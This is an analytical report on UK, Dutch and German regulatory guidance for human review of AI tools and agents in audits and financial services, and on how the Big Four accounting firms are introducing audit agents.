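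Before full certification, a firm may release a tool to a few teams for feedback. The FRC calls this limited deployment and warns that errors may be more likely at this stage, partly because the training and prompts may not be ready. Teams therefore often perform the normal procedures in full alongside the tool. KPMG took a similar approach in 2026, when it ran AI agents alongside the conventional audit of a listed company and did not rely on the agents' work (The Irish Times, *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness*, 2026).

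Running both procedures saves no work, but it protects the audit and shows the firm where the tool and its auditors disagree. Someone then has to find out which was right, since the auditors may be wrong. The comparison will not reveal errors that both miss. The FRC found that some firms ran pilots on lower-risk audits of companies outside the "public interest" category, which includes listed companies and banks. This is prudent, but a tool that works on a small private company's accounts may still fail on a bank's.

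### Board minutes and contracts

The FRC illustrates its approach with two tools at a hypothetical firm, and the human reviewer has a very different job in each.

Auditors often read the minutes of a client's board meetings to look for risks, such as a lawsuit or a plan to close a factory. In the FRC's first example, software divides the minutes into numbered passages. A language model summarises each meeting, looks for themes across the year, and combines the results into one summary. The model must cite the passage behind each statement and include a matter even if its relevance is doubtful.

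The auditor must still read the minutes. The firm also requires a closer look at the cited passages wherever the summary conflicts with what the auditor knew about the company or affects the risk assessment. The tool therefore saves little reading. It is meant to direct the auditor's attention and perhaps reveal a pattern that nobody would notice reading the minutes one meeting at a time.

The firm considered whether a more elaborate system might be accurate enough for auditors to skip reading the minutes. It decided this was too uncertain with current models and having a person read the minutes was more efficient. Because someone reads all the minutes, the firm can certify the tool even if it makes more errors in tests than would otherwise be acceptable.

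The second tool helps auditors choose which sales contracts to test. Auditors rarely test every contract, and they often pick those where the company seems most likely to have recorded revenue incorrectly. The FRC's tool reads every contract. A language model extracts terms that may indicate risk, such as a bonus, a right to a refund or an unusually long duration. It also evaluates harder questions, such as whether the customer gains control of the goods gradually or all at once. Ordinary software then calculates a risk score for each contract, and the auditor tests those that score above a threshold.

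Suppose the firm gives three points for a refund clause, two for a bonus and one for a long duration, and sets the tool to select contracts that score five or more. A long contract with a refund clause scores four, so the tool does not select it. If it also has a bonus, it scores six, and an auditor will test it. If the firm lowered the threshold to four, the tool would select both.

By default, the auditor checks whether the selection as a whole fits what they know about the company, and nobody reviews each classification. The tool refers a contract to a person when the model is not confident about what to extract or how to evaluate it. This will not catch mistakes the model makes with confidence. The firm therefore includes ambiguous contracts in its certification tests to see whether the tool refers them. These tests are the main evidence that the tool works, because nobody checks each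 contract later.

The FRC accepts less review of the contract tool than of the minutes summaries, even though the contract tool is more complicated. One difference is that auditors test the contracts the tool selects, so if it selects a harmless one, they only lose some time. Another, which the FRC does not spell out, is that auditors already read the minutes but did not read most of the contracts closely. Replacing their reading of the minutes with a summary would therefore remove a human check, while the contract tool adds a check where there was little or none.

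### Why an imperfect tool may lower audit risk

The FRC says a firm may accept a higher risk of wrong output from an AI procedure if the overall audit risk is still lower than with the alternatives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has recorded revenue wrongly on 40 of its 1,000 contracts. The auditor could test 80 contracts chosen at random, 80 selected by an AI tool, or 150 selected by the same tool with a lower threshold.

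| | 80 at random | 80 from the tool | 150 from the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstated contracts found | about 3 | 30 | 36 |
| Misstated contracts missed | about 37 | 10 | 4 |
| Contracts tested for each one found | 25 | 2.7 | 4.2 |

On average, the random selection contains 4 per cent of the 80 misstated contracts, or 3.2. It involves no reading errors, because nobody reads the contracts before choosing them, but it misses over 90 per cent of the misstated ones. The tool makes mistakes and misses a quarter of the misstated contracts, but it finds nine times as many as random selection for the same amount of testing.

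Lowering the threshold finds six more, but the auditor has to test another 70 contracts, or almost 12 for each one found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the amounts. Suppose each of the 40 contracts overstates revenue by £50,000, so the total error is £2 million, and the auditor considers anything above £600,000 material. If the company corrects every error the auditor finds, testing the first 80 contracts from the tool leaves £500,000 uncorrected, which is just below materiality. Testing all 150 leaves £200,000. Testing only 80 contracts chosen at random would leave about £1.8 million.

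However, an auditor who found three errors in a random sample of 80 would estimate that about 37 of the 1,000 contracts were wrong. The auditor would then know that the accounts had a serious problem and would do more work. The tool's selection does not support this kind of estimate, because finding 30 errors among the 80 riskiest contracts does not mean that 375 of the 1,000 are wrong. The tool is much better at finding misstated contracts, but a random sample is better for estimating how many there are.

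A random sample is also an easy standard to beat, since auditors already choose contracts by risk. The FRC's hypothetical firm compares the tool with its other risk-based methods, which is fairer. If experienced auditors would have found 28 of the 40 by choosing 80 contracts themselves, the tool would be only a slight improvement.

The firm starts with the total assurance it wants about revenue and subtracts what other procedures will provide. It then considers how thoroughly auditors will test the selected contracts, which determines how good the selection has to be. Finally, it sets the threshold, allowing for the errors seen in certification. None of these steps produces an exact number, and the FRC repeatedly describes them as professional judgement.

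The ten contracts that the tool misses stay in the accounts unless something else, such as another procedure on revenue, reveals them. While the auditors in the FRC's example test the selected contracts, the FRC also requires them to stay alert for signs that the tool has misjudged the others.

An example in the FRC's 2025 guidance shows how this might work. An audit team uses an AI tool to find unusual journals, which are entries in a company's ledger. The tool flags several because their amounts are unusual for entries with that description. The team finds that the amounts are correct and realises that the other journals with the same description, which the tool had treated as normal, might be the odd ones. It investigates those and finds that the descriptions are wrong but the transactions are genuine. The team could find what the tool had missed because the tool displayed the reason for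 each selection. The example is hypothetical, so it does not show how often auditors would manage this in practice.

The audit team could check more directly by testing some of the contracts the tool did not select. If 10 of the remaining 920 contracts were misstated, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about half the time. The FRC does not include this step in its example. It would add considerably to the work and could easily find no misstatements, but it would give the team some evidence about this client that did not depend on the certification tests.

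The missed contracts may also be the most serious. If nine of the ten involve £50,000 each and the tenth involves £700,000, the accounts are materially wrong even though the tool found three quarters of the misstated contracts. And if a manager has hidden a right to a refund in a separate letter, a tool that reads only the contracts will not find it at any threshold.

### Regulating people and not algorithms

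In a March 2026 interview for City AM's *AI will not replace auditors’ judgment, says regulator chief*, the FRC's chief executive, Richard Moriarty, said its role is to regulate those accountable for deploying, using and controlling algorithms, "not to regulate algorithms" themselves. Those accountable are the firms and what UK rules call Responsible Individuals, who include the engagement partners. In November Mark Babington, who is in charge of regulatory standards at the FRC, said that auditors must be able to explain how they used a technology, challenge its output and "stand behind the evidence", according to a Financial Times report republished by The Irish Times.

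One advantage is that the FRC does not have to approve every new version of every tool. Another is that firms cannot blame the FRC when a tool fails. The disadvantage is that the FRC may learn about a bad tool only after auditors have relied on it. If several firms buy the same product, the same fault could affect all their audits, and each firm would see only its own part of the problem.

McConnon told the conference that the FRC's inspections had not caught up with AI, according to DataSnipper. Inspectors look at audits about a year after the event, and most early uses of generative AI were for office tasks rather than audit procedures. The FRC has stressed that it did not write the guidance in response to deficiencies it had found. Given the inspection delay, that statement is weak evidence that AI tools were working well.

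In November 2026 the FRC added guidance on independence because auditors had asked what they may do with insights from AI (Umesh, 2026, *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*). For example, a tool that reads every sales contract might reveal that a client gives away too much in refunds. Telling the client's managers this may be a useful by-product of the audit, or it may amount to business advice, which auditors can provide only within strict limits. The FRC considers the risk greater when the work behind the insight was not part of the audit. So the people overseeing an agent have to consider both whether its output is correct and what they may pass on to the client.

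### What the firms had measured

In the *Thematic Review*, the FRC found that none of the six largest firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) formally monitored the effect of automated tools on audit quality. They mostly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage software licences. One firm compared usage with targets. The FRC encouraged the firms to develop measures of quality, and understood that they were looking to do so.

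The FRC had asked firms about automated tools in general, many of which did ordinary data analysis, but the business magazine Raconteur reported the finding as being about AI. The firms answered in the spring of 2024, when their generative AI was still limited to chatbots and similar aids. The finding shows that they had no established way of measuring the effect of their older, simpler tools, and so had no existing method to apply to AI agents. It does not show that they introduced agents without measuring the results.

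Akber Datoo, who runs a data consultancy, told Raconteur that without clear measures it is hard to know whether AI improves audits or just makes them more complicated. He is right, although audit quality is difficult to measure because serious failures are rare and many errors never come to light. But a firm could record how many planted errors a tool finds, how often auditors overrule it, and what they discover in the items it did not select. A firm needs figures like these to justify reducing human review.

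### Criticism from practitioners

Practitioners praised the guidance's classification of risks and its examples but found some important gaps, according to *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026) from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales.

Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's technology board, was disappointed that the FRC had "buried" automation bias in a single paragraph. The FRC mentions it in several places, including its discussions of control points and of output review. But Clark has a point, because the FRC mostly tells firms to make staff aware of the bias and train them to avoid it, without describing a method that works. This is a serious omission in guidance that lets firms choose how much to rely on human review.

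Clark also wanted advice on dealing with suppliers, since most AI tools in audits are features of products that firms already buy. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and technology, said the FRC assumes that firms have teams of specialists, which smaller firms do not have. The FRC had given some advice on suppliers in 2025, when it set out what a firm should document about an outside supplier's tool and where the firm might rely on independent assurance. A small firm still has to work out what to ask the supplier and whether the answers are good enough.

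McConnon has conceded some of this. According to DataSnipper, he said the FRC had meant the guidance to cover both firms that develop tools and firms that buy them, but had addressed it too narrowly to developers, when most firms buy. He suggested a large firm might invest more in design and testing, while a firm that buys its tool might do more review. This is reasonable, but it means smaller firms may save less time with AI than their larger competitors.

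Some readers also found the guidance dense. Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna of the audit firm RSM UK, who belonged to the FRC's working group, told ICAEW that he advises frontline auditors to focus on the two examples. McConnon said the FRC was working on more examples and might issue separate guidance on how to evaluate AI output that has no simple right answer.

He also said that the expected level of human review could be very different within a few years, although the profession had not yet reached that point. The FRC planned to examine later in 2026 how the eight largest UK firms use generative AI, and to share its findings with the rest of the market.

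## Dutch and German guidance for auditors, and the UK financial regulator's findings

The FRC lets a UK audit firm review an AI tool's output less closely if the firm has tested the tool more thoroughly. Dutch and German auditors also have guidance on how to balance testing against review. This balance is harder for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks, insurers and investment firms, because some of these firms' AI systems answer customers without anyone reading the answer first.

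### What force the texts have

The Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) supervises audit firms as well as financial markets, and can impose fines and revoke licences. It took 23 formal measures across all its work in 2025, including eight fines, according to its *Annual report 2025*. The AFM visited 13 audit firms to prepare its guidance for auditors, *12 Building blocks for controlled use of auditing tools* (2025). It examined the firms' quality controls and some of their audit files, and spoke to the suppliers of eight tools.

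The AFM's building blocks are not binding, and each firm decides which ones it needs and whether it needs any others. But the AFM expects firms to assess themselves against the blocks, and it said it would pay more attention to audit tools in its reviews over the coming years. Several blocks also apply Dutch auditing standards, which are binding. For example, a firm may choose not to keep a library of approved prompts, but it must follow up the exceptions that a tool finds.

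In Germany, all auditors belong to a chamber, the Wirtschaftsprüferkammer (WPK). It runs their exams, admits them to the profession and supervises them, except in audits of public-interest entities, according to PwC's *WPK-Wahl 2026*. The WPK's *Fragen und Antworten zum Einsatz von künstlicher Intelligenz in der WP-Praxis* (2026), dated 21 May 2026, answers questions about using AI in audit firms. Bourgon (2025) reported that the WPK's AI committee drafted an earlier edition and the WPK's board approved it. The 2026 edition explains duties that already bind auditors under German law and the profession's own rules, so an auditor who departs from it is presumably at fault only if they have also breached one of those duties.

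The FCA's *AI in financial services*, published on 19 October 2026, describes good and poor practice. It draws on the FCA's supervision, its contacts with industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test AI products. The paper contains no new rules, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. Firms must still follow the existing ones, including the Consumer Duty, which requires them to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), treats the paper as a guide to what the FCA's supervisors are likely to examine.

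### Checking the data first

The AFM arranges its twelve blocks in four layers: risk management, input data, audit tools in general, and generative AI. It wants firms to have the first three layers firmly in place before they use generative AI. Blocks 4 to 6 cover the input data, which a review of the output may not test.

Suppose an agent searches a manufacturer's ledger for payments that the same employee both entered and approved. If 30 people can log in as administrators and change the names on entries, the agent may miss such payments, and a manager who compares its result with the ledger will miss them too. Block 4 therefore requires the auditor to assess the company's IT controls, including who can change what. If the controls are weak, the auditor can sometimes compensate by checking whether the people with powerful accounts used them to change anything. The AFM criticises one case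 in which an IT specialist had reported risks of this kind and the auditor used the tool without resolving them.

Under block 5, the auditor reconciles the data with the accounting records and, where necessary, with original documents. Block 6 covers the transfer of data from the client's system to the tool. If the client exports 40,000 entries and the agent receives only 39,200, even a perfect check will miss 2 per cent of the ledger. Reviewing the matches would not reveal the gap, but comparing the number of rows before and after the transfer would, and it takes a few seconds.

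### What Dutch auditors must do with the output

Block 9 requires auditors to follow up on what a tool finds. At several firms, the AFM saw auditors use tools to compare movements of goods with bank transactions, to confirm that sales were genuine and in the right period. The tools flagged outliers above a threshold the auditors had set in advance. The auditors did not investigate all the material outliers, and did not check delivery notes to see whether the goods had left. They ignored a useful warning, whereas the usual concern is that auditors will trust a tool too much.

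Block 11 says that results from generative AI must be verifiable or replicable, especially when auditors use them as evidence. A tool that displays the relevant part of an invoice next to the amount it extracted makes verification easy. Some results, such as a machine-learning model's estimate from ledger entries and online data, have no single source to check. For these, the AFM accepts a well-tested model if the firm could reproduce its results within an acceptable margin of error.

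Replication is much weaker than verification, because an agent that always reads a credit note as an invoice will produce the same wrong total every time. The AFM's requirement that the firm test the model first partly solves this, but then the assurance comes from the test rather than the replication.

Block 12 makes the auditor responsible for the results. The AFM says that the auditor must assess any AI output before using it, and must independently judge when it needs further human verification. The AFM worries that fluent, well-presented output makes people less critical, which it calls a "halo effect".

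To counter this, the AFM praises tools that stop after each step until the auditor confirms having reviewed the output. One such tool also displays a reliability score and a reminder of the risks. The AFM says this ensures that the auditor pauses to validate the output, but the tool can only record that somebody clicked. The AFM gives no figures on how many errors auditors catch at these stops. Like the FRC, it also approves of auditors forming their own view before consulting AI. In its example, auditors assess the risk of fraud themselves, then ask an AI tool what they have missed.

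The AFM found that it was not always clear where in an audit the team had used generative AI. A partner who does not know that an agent prepared a schedule has no reason to review it differently. The AFM also found, as the FRC had in the UK, that firms did not systematically monitor how their tools affected audit quality. For 74 per cent of tools, firms had only estimates of how much teams used them.

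The guidance contains little about agents. The largest Dutch firms told the AFM that 12 per cent of the tools they planned to use in 2025 contained AI of some kind, and firms were only experimenting with agents that prepare or partly perform audit procedures. The AFM says agents act autonomously and gain access to IT systems, so firms need additional policies and controls for them. It does not say which actions need a person's approval or when an agent must stop.

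### When German auditors may check less

The WPK is more explicit about when an auditor can rely on AI output without a separate check. If a suitable tool makes few errors and the matter is simple, its output may be sufficient audit evidence on its own. For complex questions that strongly affect the result, the auditor generally cannot yet rely on AI output alone and must at least check that it makes professional sense. If doubts remain, the auditor should use the output only to check whether the findings of other procedures are plausible.

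How much the auditor checks afterwards therefore depends on how likely the tool is to be wrong at the task and how much the answer matters. Suppose an agent is wrong 5 per cent of the time at two tasks. In the first, it reads 2,000 rent invoices averaging €500. It will get about 100 wrong, and if each error is as large as the invoice, the errors will total about €50,000. In the second, it estimates what the company will have to pay in a lawsuit, and its errors are €3 million each. An auditor who considers €600,000 material might tolerate the first risk without checking every invoice, but a single error in the second task would make the accounts materially wrong.

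The WPK applies the same principles to an agent's work as to work that an auditor delegates to qualified staff. For important and complex matters, auditors must perform separate procedures to make the agent's result their own. In the lawsuit, for example, an auditor might estimate the cost from the lawyers' letters.

The WPK allows auditors to rely on trustworthy third-party statements about the tool's error rate, which will help small firms that cannot test tools themselves. But a vendor's figure may not apply to a particular client. A tool that misreads one in 500 typed invoices may do far worse on a client whose suppliers write them by hand.

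The WPK also says that detecting invented information is always important when auditors use generative AI. This is hard to reconcile with relying on output that nobody has checked. Ordinary software could help by checking that every invoice number the agent cites exists in the client's files. That would catch an invented invoice, but not a misread amount on a real one.

Banning AI or ignoring it also has risks. The WPK warns that if a firm's leaders do not deal with the subject, staff may turn to unsuitable free tools. It recommends that the firm's quality rules specify which AI systems staff may use, and for what. Without such rules, the people responsible do not know that staff are using a tool, so they cannot decide how much to check it.

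### Oversight of systems that deal with customers

The Bank of England and the FCA published a survey on 26 October 2026, which Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises. Of the 105 firms that answered the full survey, 80 per cent had deployed agents, mainly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

The FCA expects agents to do more. In July it published the Mills Review, a study of how AI could change retail finance by 2030. According to the law firm TLT, the review describes a spectrum of five roles for people, from doing tasks themselves to setting boundaries, granting permissions and overseeing outcomes. The first three roles are operator, collaborator and consultant, the same names Feng and colleagues gave the first three levels of their scale.

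In its October paper, the FCA says firms should maintain meaningful human oversight and not treat it as a box-ticking exercise, the National Law Review reports. It also describes good practice in which the people overseeing a system are trained, keep monitoring it after launch, and have a clear route for escalating problems. Senior managers also take reasonable steps to understand the risks in their own areas, and get expert help if they need it.

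*FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (The Paypers, 2026) describes an FCA example in which a firm keeps a live list of signs that a customer may be vulnerable. The firm's chatbot uses the list to flag customers who may need a human adviser. Advisers can then concentrate on the conversations where they are most useful, but the chatbot may miss a customer who describes a problem in an unusual way. Lewis Silkin notes that the FCA warned against relying too heavily on language models to spot vulnerability without testing and safeguards.

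The weak practice often began before launch. Some firms deployed AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, the National Law Review reports. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge a decision. For example, a clerk might notice that a chatbot is giving customers the wrong deadline for complaints, but not know who can correct it or switch it off. Other firms had no formal process for testing and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in their records. The Paypers adds that some firms did not adapt their monitoring when their systems changed. By contrast, an independent ethics panel at one firm reviewed proposed uses before deployment.

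### Owners and permissions

A firm can oversee its agents only if it knows which ones it has, who is responsible for each and what each may do. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the FCA's paper, advises firms to map where they use AI, including through suppliers. It says the FCA will expect a firm to be able to explain who oversees a model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying it. These may be different people, such as a lending team manager who monitors a credit agent and a head of retail banking who is accountable for the decision to use it.

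A separate FCA review of AI in cyber security gives examples of how firms restrict what a model can do, including limits on its permissions, controls on its access to sensitive systems, and human approval for higher-risk actions (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026).

The FCA also plans to work with industry, other regulators and AI developers on a framework for agents in finance. The Paypers reports that the framework will cover an agent's identity, its delegated authority, accountability and the execution of transactions. Under it, a firm might record that a refund agent belongs to the head of customer service, can pay up to £100 without approval and cannot change a customer's bank details. Such a record would be just as useful in an audit firm, where an agent might be allowed to read a client's ledger but not to write to the client's bank.

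On 24 November the FCA followed its October paper with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Financial firms and their senior managers remain responsible when they use agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). Technology companies may also need to comply with financial regulation if their agents arrange loans, make payments or invest for consumers, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026).

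### Check, approve or intervene

The AFM comes closest to requiring a person to check every output. It says auditors must assess the AI output they use, and any output that serves as evidence must be verifiable or replicable. But it does not say whether a manager who examines 300 of an agent's 40,000 matches has assessed the other 39,700. The manager might argue that the output is the finished schedule and that checking a sample is a reasonable way to assess it. The WPK says more clearly that a person does not need to check each result if the work is simple and the tool is reliable.

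The practice the FCA praises is closer to being able to intervene. People test the system before launch, monitor it, and take over when something goes wrong. In the FCA's cyber security review, people also approve higher-risk actions in advance.

This difference makes sense because an audit team has weeks to find a mistake in its evidence before the partner signs the report, while a bank's customer may act on a chatbot's answer within a minute. Checking every answer before the customer sees it would make the chatbot nearly useless, but checking a week later might be too late to help.

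Some of an audit agent's work is more like the bank's. If the agent emails a client's confidential sales figures to the wrong customer, the manager who later reviews the file can discover the mistake but cannot undo it. An audit firm that follows the Dutch or German guidance on checking evidence must therefore still decide which actions an agent may take without approval.

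## How the four largest firms are introducing audit agents

Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, the "Big Four" accounting firms, first gave their auditors AI assistants that answer questions and draft text, and began adding agents in 2025 and 2026. The firms are fairly open about when they introduce agents and what tasks the agents do, but they disclose much less about how well the agents work. Most of the public information comes from the firms' press releases and interviews with their executives.

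The firms often say that agents "support" audit work, which can mean very different things. When an auditor has to work out what a company owes on a lease, one agent might find the page with the rent increases and leave the rest to the auditor. Another might read the lease, calculate the debt and write the working paper, so that the auditor only has to review it. A firm could truthfully say in both cases that agents support its lease testing.

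### EY: simple tasks on every audit

According to Bloomberg Tax's *EY Arms Auditors With AI as Firm Aims to Sustain Quality Gains* (2025), EY's auditors used generative AI in autumn 2025 to search accounting and auditing guidance and to match figures in a client's financial statements with EY's own documents. Other new tools examined the computer code behind a client's financial controls and searched outside information for risks. Richard Jackson, who leads EY's work on AI in assurance, said agents would follow in 2026, starting with lower-risk areas of the audit.

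On 7 April 2026, EY launched agents worldwide in Canvas, the software platform its teams use to run audits (EY, 2026). EY has 130,000 assurance staff and performs 160,000 audits a year on the platform. These figures show the size of the launch, but not how many teams use the agents or what they use them for.

The first agents mostly help with project management. Accounting Today's *EY embeds AI agents into audits* lists uses including assigning tasks, requesting information, drafting review notes and summarising documentation, such as all the conclusions in the audit file about one matter. Most mistakes in this work are easy to correct. For example, if an agent assigns the cash testing to someone who is on holiday, the team will soon notice.

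Review notes are the comments a manager writes on a junior's working papers, such as "Why did we accept a photocopy of this contract?" Writing them is part of supervising the audit. An agent may well spot a missing signature that a tired manager would overlook. But a manager who only forwards the agent's notes has not reviewed the papers, even though the file will look as if the manager reviewed them thoroughly.

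EY said it had piloted the agents extensively and successfully. Marc Jeshonneck, who leads the transformation of its assurance practice, told Accounting Today that the pilots had shown where agents add value and how much training and human review they need. EY has not published the results, so outsiders cannot tell how much review it decided on or why.

More important agents were due later in 2026. They would reconcile a client's documents with external evidence and help draft standard working papers. In August, Alkan reported in ACCA's magazine that they were still due that year, but EY does not appear to have announced their release by late November.

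On 19 November EY introduced a new job in the US, "Assurance Forward Deployed Engineers", for people who combine knowledge of auditing with AI and engineering skills. In April Jeshonneck had said that EY's training was not meant to turn auditors into data scientists, but by August EY was turning auditors into AI developers, according to *EY leverages AI for audit* (Cohn, 2026). Auditors who know the client may build more useful tools than a distant technology team would, but EY would need to decide which tools require central testing before a team relies on them.

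EY's pilots also went further than its first release. *In This Critical Part of Audits, the Accountant's Role Is Shrinking Fast* (Maurer, 2026, Wall Street Journal) describes one in which EY's agents make a preliminary selection of items to test and request the supporting documents. The client's own agents collect and send the documents, and EY's agents then prepare working papers for people to review.

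This would save both sides a lot of email, but it would also remove people from most of the exchange. A junior who asks a client's accountant for a delivery note may learn something from a hesitant answer, which an agent that receives only the file would miss. Auditors also try to keep some of their tests unpredictable so that a dishonest manager cannot prepare for them. If a client's agent handles every request from EY, it could build a detailed record of what EY's agents tend to select. It would therefore make sense for an auditor to check the selection, and sometimes change it, before the request goes out.

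EY expects its agents to "support all end-to-end audit activities by 2028". Bloomberg Law's *EY Weaves Advanced AI Into Corporate Financial Audits Globally* (2026) described the same plan as agents touching each step of the audit over the next two years. Neither wording means agents will perform every step. Jeshonneck said that in 2028 people would still be responsible for decisions, form their own expectations, review output, challenge anomalies and lead conversations with clients.

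### KPMG: from assistants to testing agents

KPMG gave agents real audit tests earlier, but its first tools were assistants. In April 2024 it began giving auditors Microsoft's Copilot, which they used with a chat tool to turn client meetings into descriptions and flowcharts of the clients' processes. In July 2024 it built generative AI into Clara, its audit platform, for 90,000 auditors. The assistant could search board minutes for possible accounting and fraud risks and help auditors design tests, according to Going Concern's *Maybe AI Will Help KPMG Finally Get Gud at Auditing*.

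On 22 April 2025, KPMG (2025) announced agents for audit tests, including vouching expenses (checking them against invoices), searching for unrecorded liabilities, and testing accrued expenses (costs incurred but not yet paid).

The search for unrecorded liabilities works in the opposite direction from vouching. Suppose a contractor repairs a machine in December and sends a bill for £80,000 in January. If the company forgot to record the cost in December, an agent could vouch every December entry correctly and still miss the repair. The auditor has to start from the January bills and payments and check which belong to December.

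Thomas Mackenzie, KPMG's US audit chief technology officer, told Adam Zaki how the agent changes an expense test. The steps below combine his account with Maurer's description of the manual method.

| Step | Manual test | Test with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which expenses to test | Auditor | Agent |
| Obtain the invoices | Auditor requests and collects them | Agent takes in electronic copies |
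| Extract dates and amounts | Auditor, usually into a spreadsheet | Agent |
| Compare them with the ledger | Auditor | Agent |
| Write the working paper | Auditor | Agent |
| Review the results and apply judgement | Auditor | Auditor |

The agent does this test, by the standard of the lease example. Mackenzie said the auditor still guides the agent by selecting the right data and method, but he also said the agent identifies which expenses need testing. It is unclear how these statements fit together. A reviewer who sees 60 matched invoices may conclude that expenses are fine and miss that the agent selected none of the payments to consultants. The reviewer therefore needs to see both the matches and how the agent chose which expenses to test.

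Mackenzie's main argument for the agents is that they work consistently and can cover more data. He compared sampling to dropping a bucket in a river, and testing everything to placing a filter across it that catches "everything that flows through". Full coverage helps find rare errors in dates and amounts, but an agent catches only what it was designed to catch. One that compares every recorded expense with an invoice will find wrong amounts, but not the £80,000 repair that never entered the ledger.

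### KPMG's orchestration agents and the 2028 date

According to Maurer, KPMG's auditors in April 2026 still prompted agents to perform separate tasks, evaluated the tests, and passed the work to other agents. KPMG planned to hand this coordination to orchestration agents, each of which could manage more than 20 others. It planned to start a pilot that summer and fully deploy agents on certain tests in 2027.

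The old arrangement is slow, but it has built-in control points because an auditor sees each agent's work before the next agent uses it. An orchestration agent would pass the work on immediately. KPMG could keep some of these control points, for example by having the agent wait for approval whenever the first results contain an unusual number of exceptions. KPMG has not published where its orchestration agents must stop.

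Some accounts give 2028 or 2029 as the date for full rollout. Their likely source is a KPMG briefing presentation that Maurer described. In it, KPMG divided the work into routine testing, review of that testing, data collection and risk assessment. Routine testing was the only category with no human team assigned "within two to three years", which from April 2026 means 2028 or 2029. Mackenzie said of routine testing, "I think there will be next to no human beings in that bubble."

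Maurer also reported that some Big Four leaders expect agents to contribute 20 to 30 per cent of a typical audit by 2029, replacing roughly that share of human effort. An audit that now takes people 5,000 hours would then take them 3,500 to 4,000. So even if these plans succeed, people will do most of the audit and will review the agents' work.

However, "routine" testing is a broad category. Maurer's list includes payroll, expenses, cash, unrecorded liabilities, money that customers owe, purchases of buildings and equipment, and the cost of goods sold. Many of these tests are repetitive, but some of the amounts are among the largest in the accounts. An agent might handle 5,000 ordinary wage payments well but still need close supervision when testing a single large bank balance in a country where the company does no business.

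By November 2026, KPMG had rolled out Clara intelligence, the system behind its US launch, to more than 125 US audit teams and 500 teams worldwide. Under its new schedule, the firm aims to use the system in all its US private company audits in 2027 and will introduce it for public companies in phases. KPMG did not report separately on the summer pilot of orchestration agents.

The tasks in the November announcement are more modest than those in the April presentation. Agents draft preliminary risk assessments, coordinate requests to the client, and automate parts of control testing and sample evaluation. Data software analyses every transaction in selected areas and lists the outliers for auditors to investigate. KPMG says this has shortened some audits by up to three and a half weeks. That figure is the maximum, and it does not measure audit quality.

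Mackenzie told Zaki that KPMG starts with a pilot, moves to a limited deployment, and then scales up. He said this lets KPMG control the rollout, show regulators that the technology improves audit quality, and avoid surprises, though he accepted that it was not the fastest way. The sequence is prudent, but a firm that runs a pilot to show regulators an improvement also has to be willing to find none.

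### A parallel audit with 100 agents

The most ambitious publicly known test is Project Exponential, which KPMG's UK firm ran alongside a conventional audit in 2026. The firm used more than 100 agents on the accounts of a company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized UK listed companies, according to the Financial Times report in The Irish Times.

A team built the agents in four months. The agents gathered and analysed data, documented their work, suggested next steps to one another and drafted conclusions. People still set the agents' objectives, supplied information about the company and its earlier audits, checked the work periodically and challenged the conclusions. An audit partner then signed off the experimental audit. It was much closer to an audit done by agents than anything in EY's April release.

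Cath Burnet, KPMG's UK head of audit, said the agents had gone deeper than the regular team in several cases and had sometimes asked "better questions". In one area an agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents, and a person had to step in.

The results are encouraging but hard to interpret. Burnet did not say how many questions the agents asked, how many were useful, or whether any exposed a misstatement that the auditors had missed. An agent that asks 200 questions, five of them excellent, may take up more of the team's time than it saves. KPMG reported one failure, but there may have been others that nobody noticed.

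The agents also had help that a busy team might not give them. KPMG said two partners and a director worked on the project with senior managers and junior staff, but did not disclose the team's size. People who have just built a system know its weak points and have a reason to watch it closely. An ordinary audit team would probably watch it less closely in the system's third year of use.

KPMG plans to extend the project to as many as 20 larger audits, and hopes eventually to offer AI-based audits to clients. Burnet said the technology was not yet available at the scale needed for thousands of audits, few companies had clean enough data, and some might not want the service. The system keeps a timestamped log of the agents' interactions with documents, down to individual characters. This would help an investigator trace a known error. A reviewer with a few hours could read only a tiny part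 of the log, so KPMG still has to decide what to show the reviewer first.

### PwC's end-to-end audit

PwC sounds further along. In October 2025 Shawn Panson, who leads the transformation of its US assurance practice, said that an end-to-end, AI-integrated audit process would be "in place for calendar 2026 audits". He added, "That's our hope," according to CFO Brew's *A look at PwC’s ‘next generation’ audit* (2025). Alkan repeated the claim in August 2026 without that qualification.

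"AI-integrated" means that AI is used in each phase, which is a much weaker claim than saying that agents perform each phase. PwC presented eight tools at the October briefing, some in use and others still in pilots. ChatNational, a chatbot that answers questions about accounting and auditing rules, had been in use for a year. Evidence Match compares two records, such as a ledger entry and a bank statement, and leaves auditors to resolve the differences. According to Bloomberg Tax, PwC's auditors had also been using an automated planning tool since August 2025, and agents supported their tests of controls and financial statements. The planning tool takes records from the previous audit and updates the client's risks.

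PwC also has two US tools for the step before testing. Acquisition Hub and Data PRO collect information from clients, convert it to a standard format and check it for common errors, according to Bramwell's *PwC Launches New AI-Enabled Tools to Help Enhance Audit Quality*. This is useful preparation for agents, since the Dutch regulator found that even a good tool can fail if its input data is poor.

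Panson told Maurer that Evidence Match could process 30 types of document by April 2026, whereas six months earlier it could read only basic PDFs. PwC was also trying agents on harder tests, such as checking whether a drug company had recorded US rebates properly. At the end of the year, a drug company often has to estimate how much it will pay back to insurers and government programmes on drugs it has already sold. No invoice shows this amount, so an agent that is excellent at matching documents may be poor at checking the estimate.

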